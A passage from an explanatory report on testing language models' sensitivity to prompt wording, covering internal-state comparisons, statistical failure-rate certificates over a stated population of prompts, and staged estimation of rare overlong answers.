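The analysis is more useful as an explanation. Within each family, models with higher average bounds also tended to give answers that depended more on the prompt. Typing errors generally moved the internal states further apart than paraphrases did, which fits the larger losses from typos in Brittlebench. Liu and Chu also replaced the internal state for one prompt with the state for another. On Qwen1.5-4B, making this swap three-quarters of the way through the model reduced the average change in log probability from 2.49 to 0.73, which corresponds to a change in probability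 by a factor of about 2 instead of about 12. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and several were old.

### Certificates for a stated population of prompts

A certificate bounds the probability of failure over a population of prompts that the tester can describe exactly, such as all the prompts a given program can generate, rather than for each individual prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) cites Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) as an example of work that provides such probabilistic guarantees.

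The simplest version uses the zero-count calculation again. The tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from the stated population and runs each once. With no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.30%, and with five failures it is 1.05%. Whatever the model's internals, this procedure gives a limit below the true probability at most 5% of the time. These limits are close to the best possible for the number of samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder formula, gives 3.9% with no failures. But even the exact limit can't fall much below 3 divided by the number of prompts. It also applies only to the average over the population, so some prompts could still fail every time.

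Eshra and colleagues reach lower probabilities by estimating them in stages. Their program turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. They studied how often such a prompt causes an extremely long or repetitive answer. For length, the program runs 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It makes small random changes to these prompts, rejects any change whose answer falls below the cut-off, and so builds a new set of 1,000. Then it selects the longest tenth again. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the program made three such selections, after which 33.5% of the prompts led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is

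$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 \approx 0.034\%$$

This took 3,700 runs. Direct sampling would be expected to find about one such answer in that many runs. The figure is an estimate without a guaranteed limit. The method agreed with direct sampling in the four cases the team checked, but they make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities.

The estimates depended heavily on the population. With one surrogate, 54.5% of prompts caused an overlong answer from Nemotron-Nano-9B, but only 0.9% did with another. Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities are meant for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in use. The prompts are unlikely to resemble anything a user would type. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude.

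A certificate can still be useful when real prompts differ slightly from the stated population. Suppose at least 99% of real use follows that population, where the failure probability is at most 0.30%. Even if the model failed on all the remaining prompts, the overall failure rate would be at most 0.99 × 0.30% + 1%, or about 1.3%. The tester would need records of real use to justify the 99%. That share soon matters more than the size of the test, since a million test prompts without a failure would lower the certified limit to 0.0003% but leave the limit for real use at about 1%. No similar correction works for the worst-case failure probability, because a single unfamiliar prompt could raise it from almost zero to 100%.
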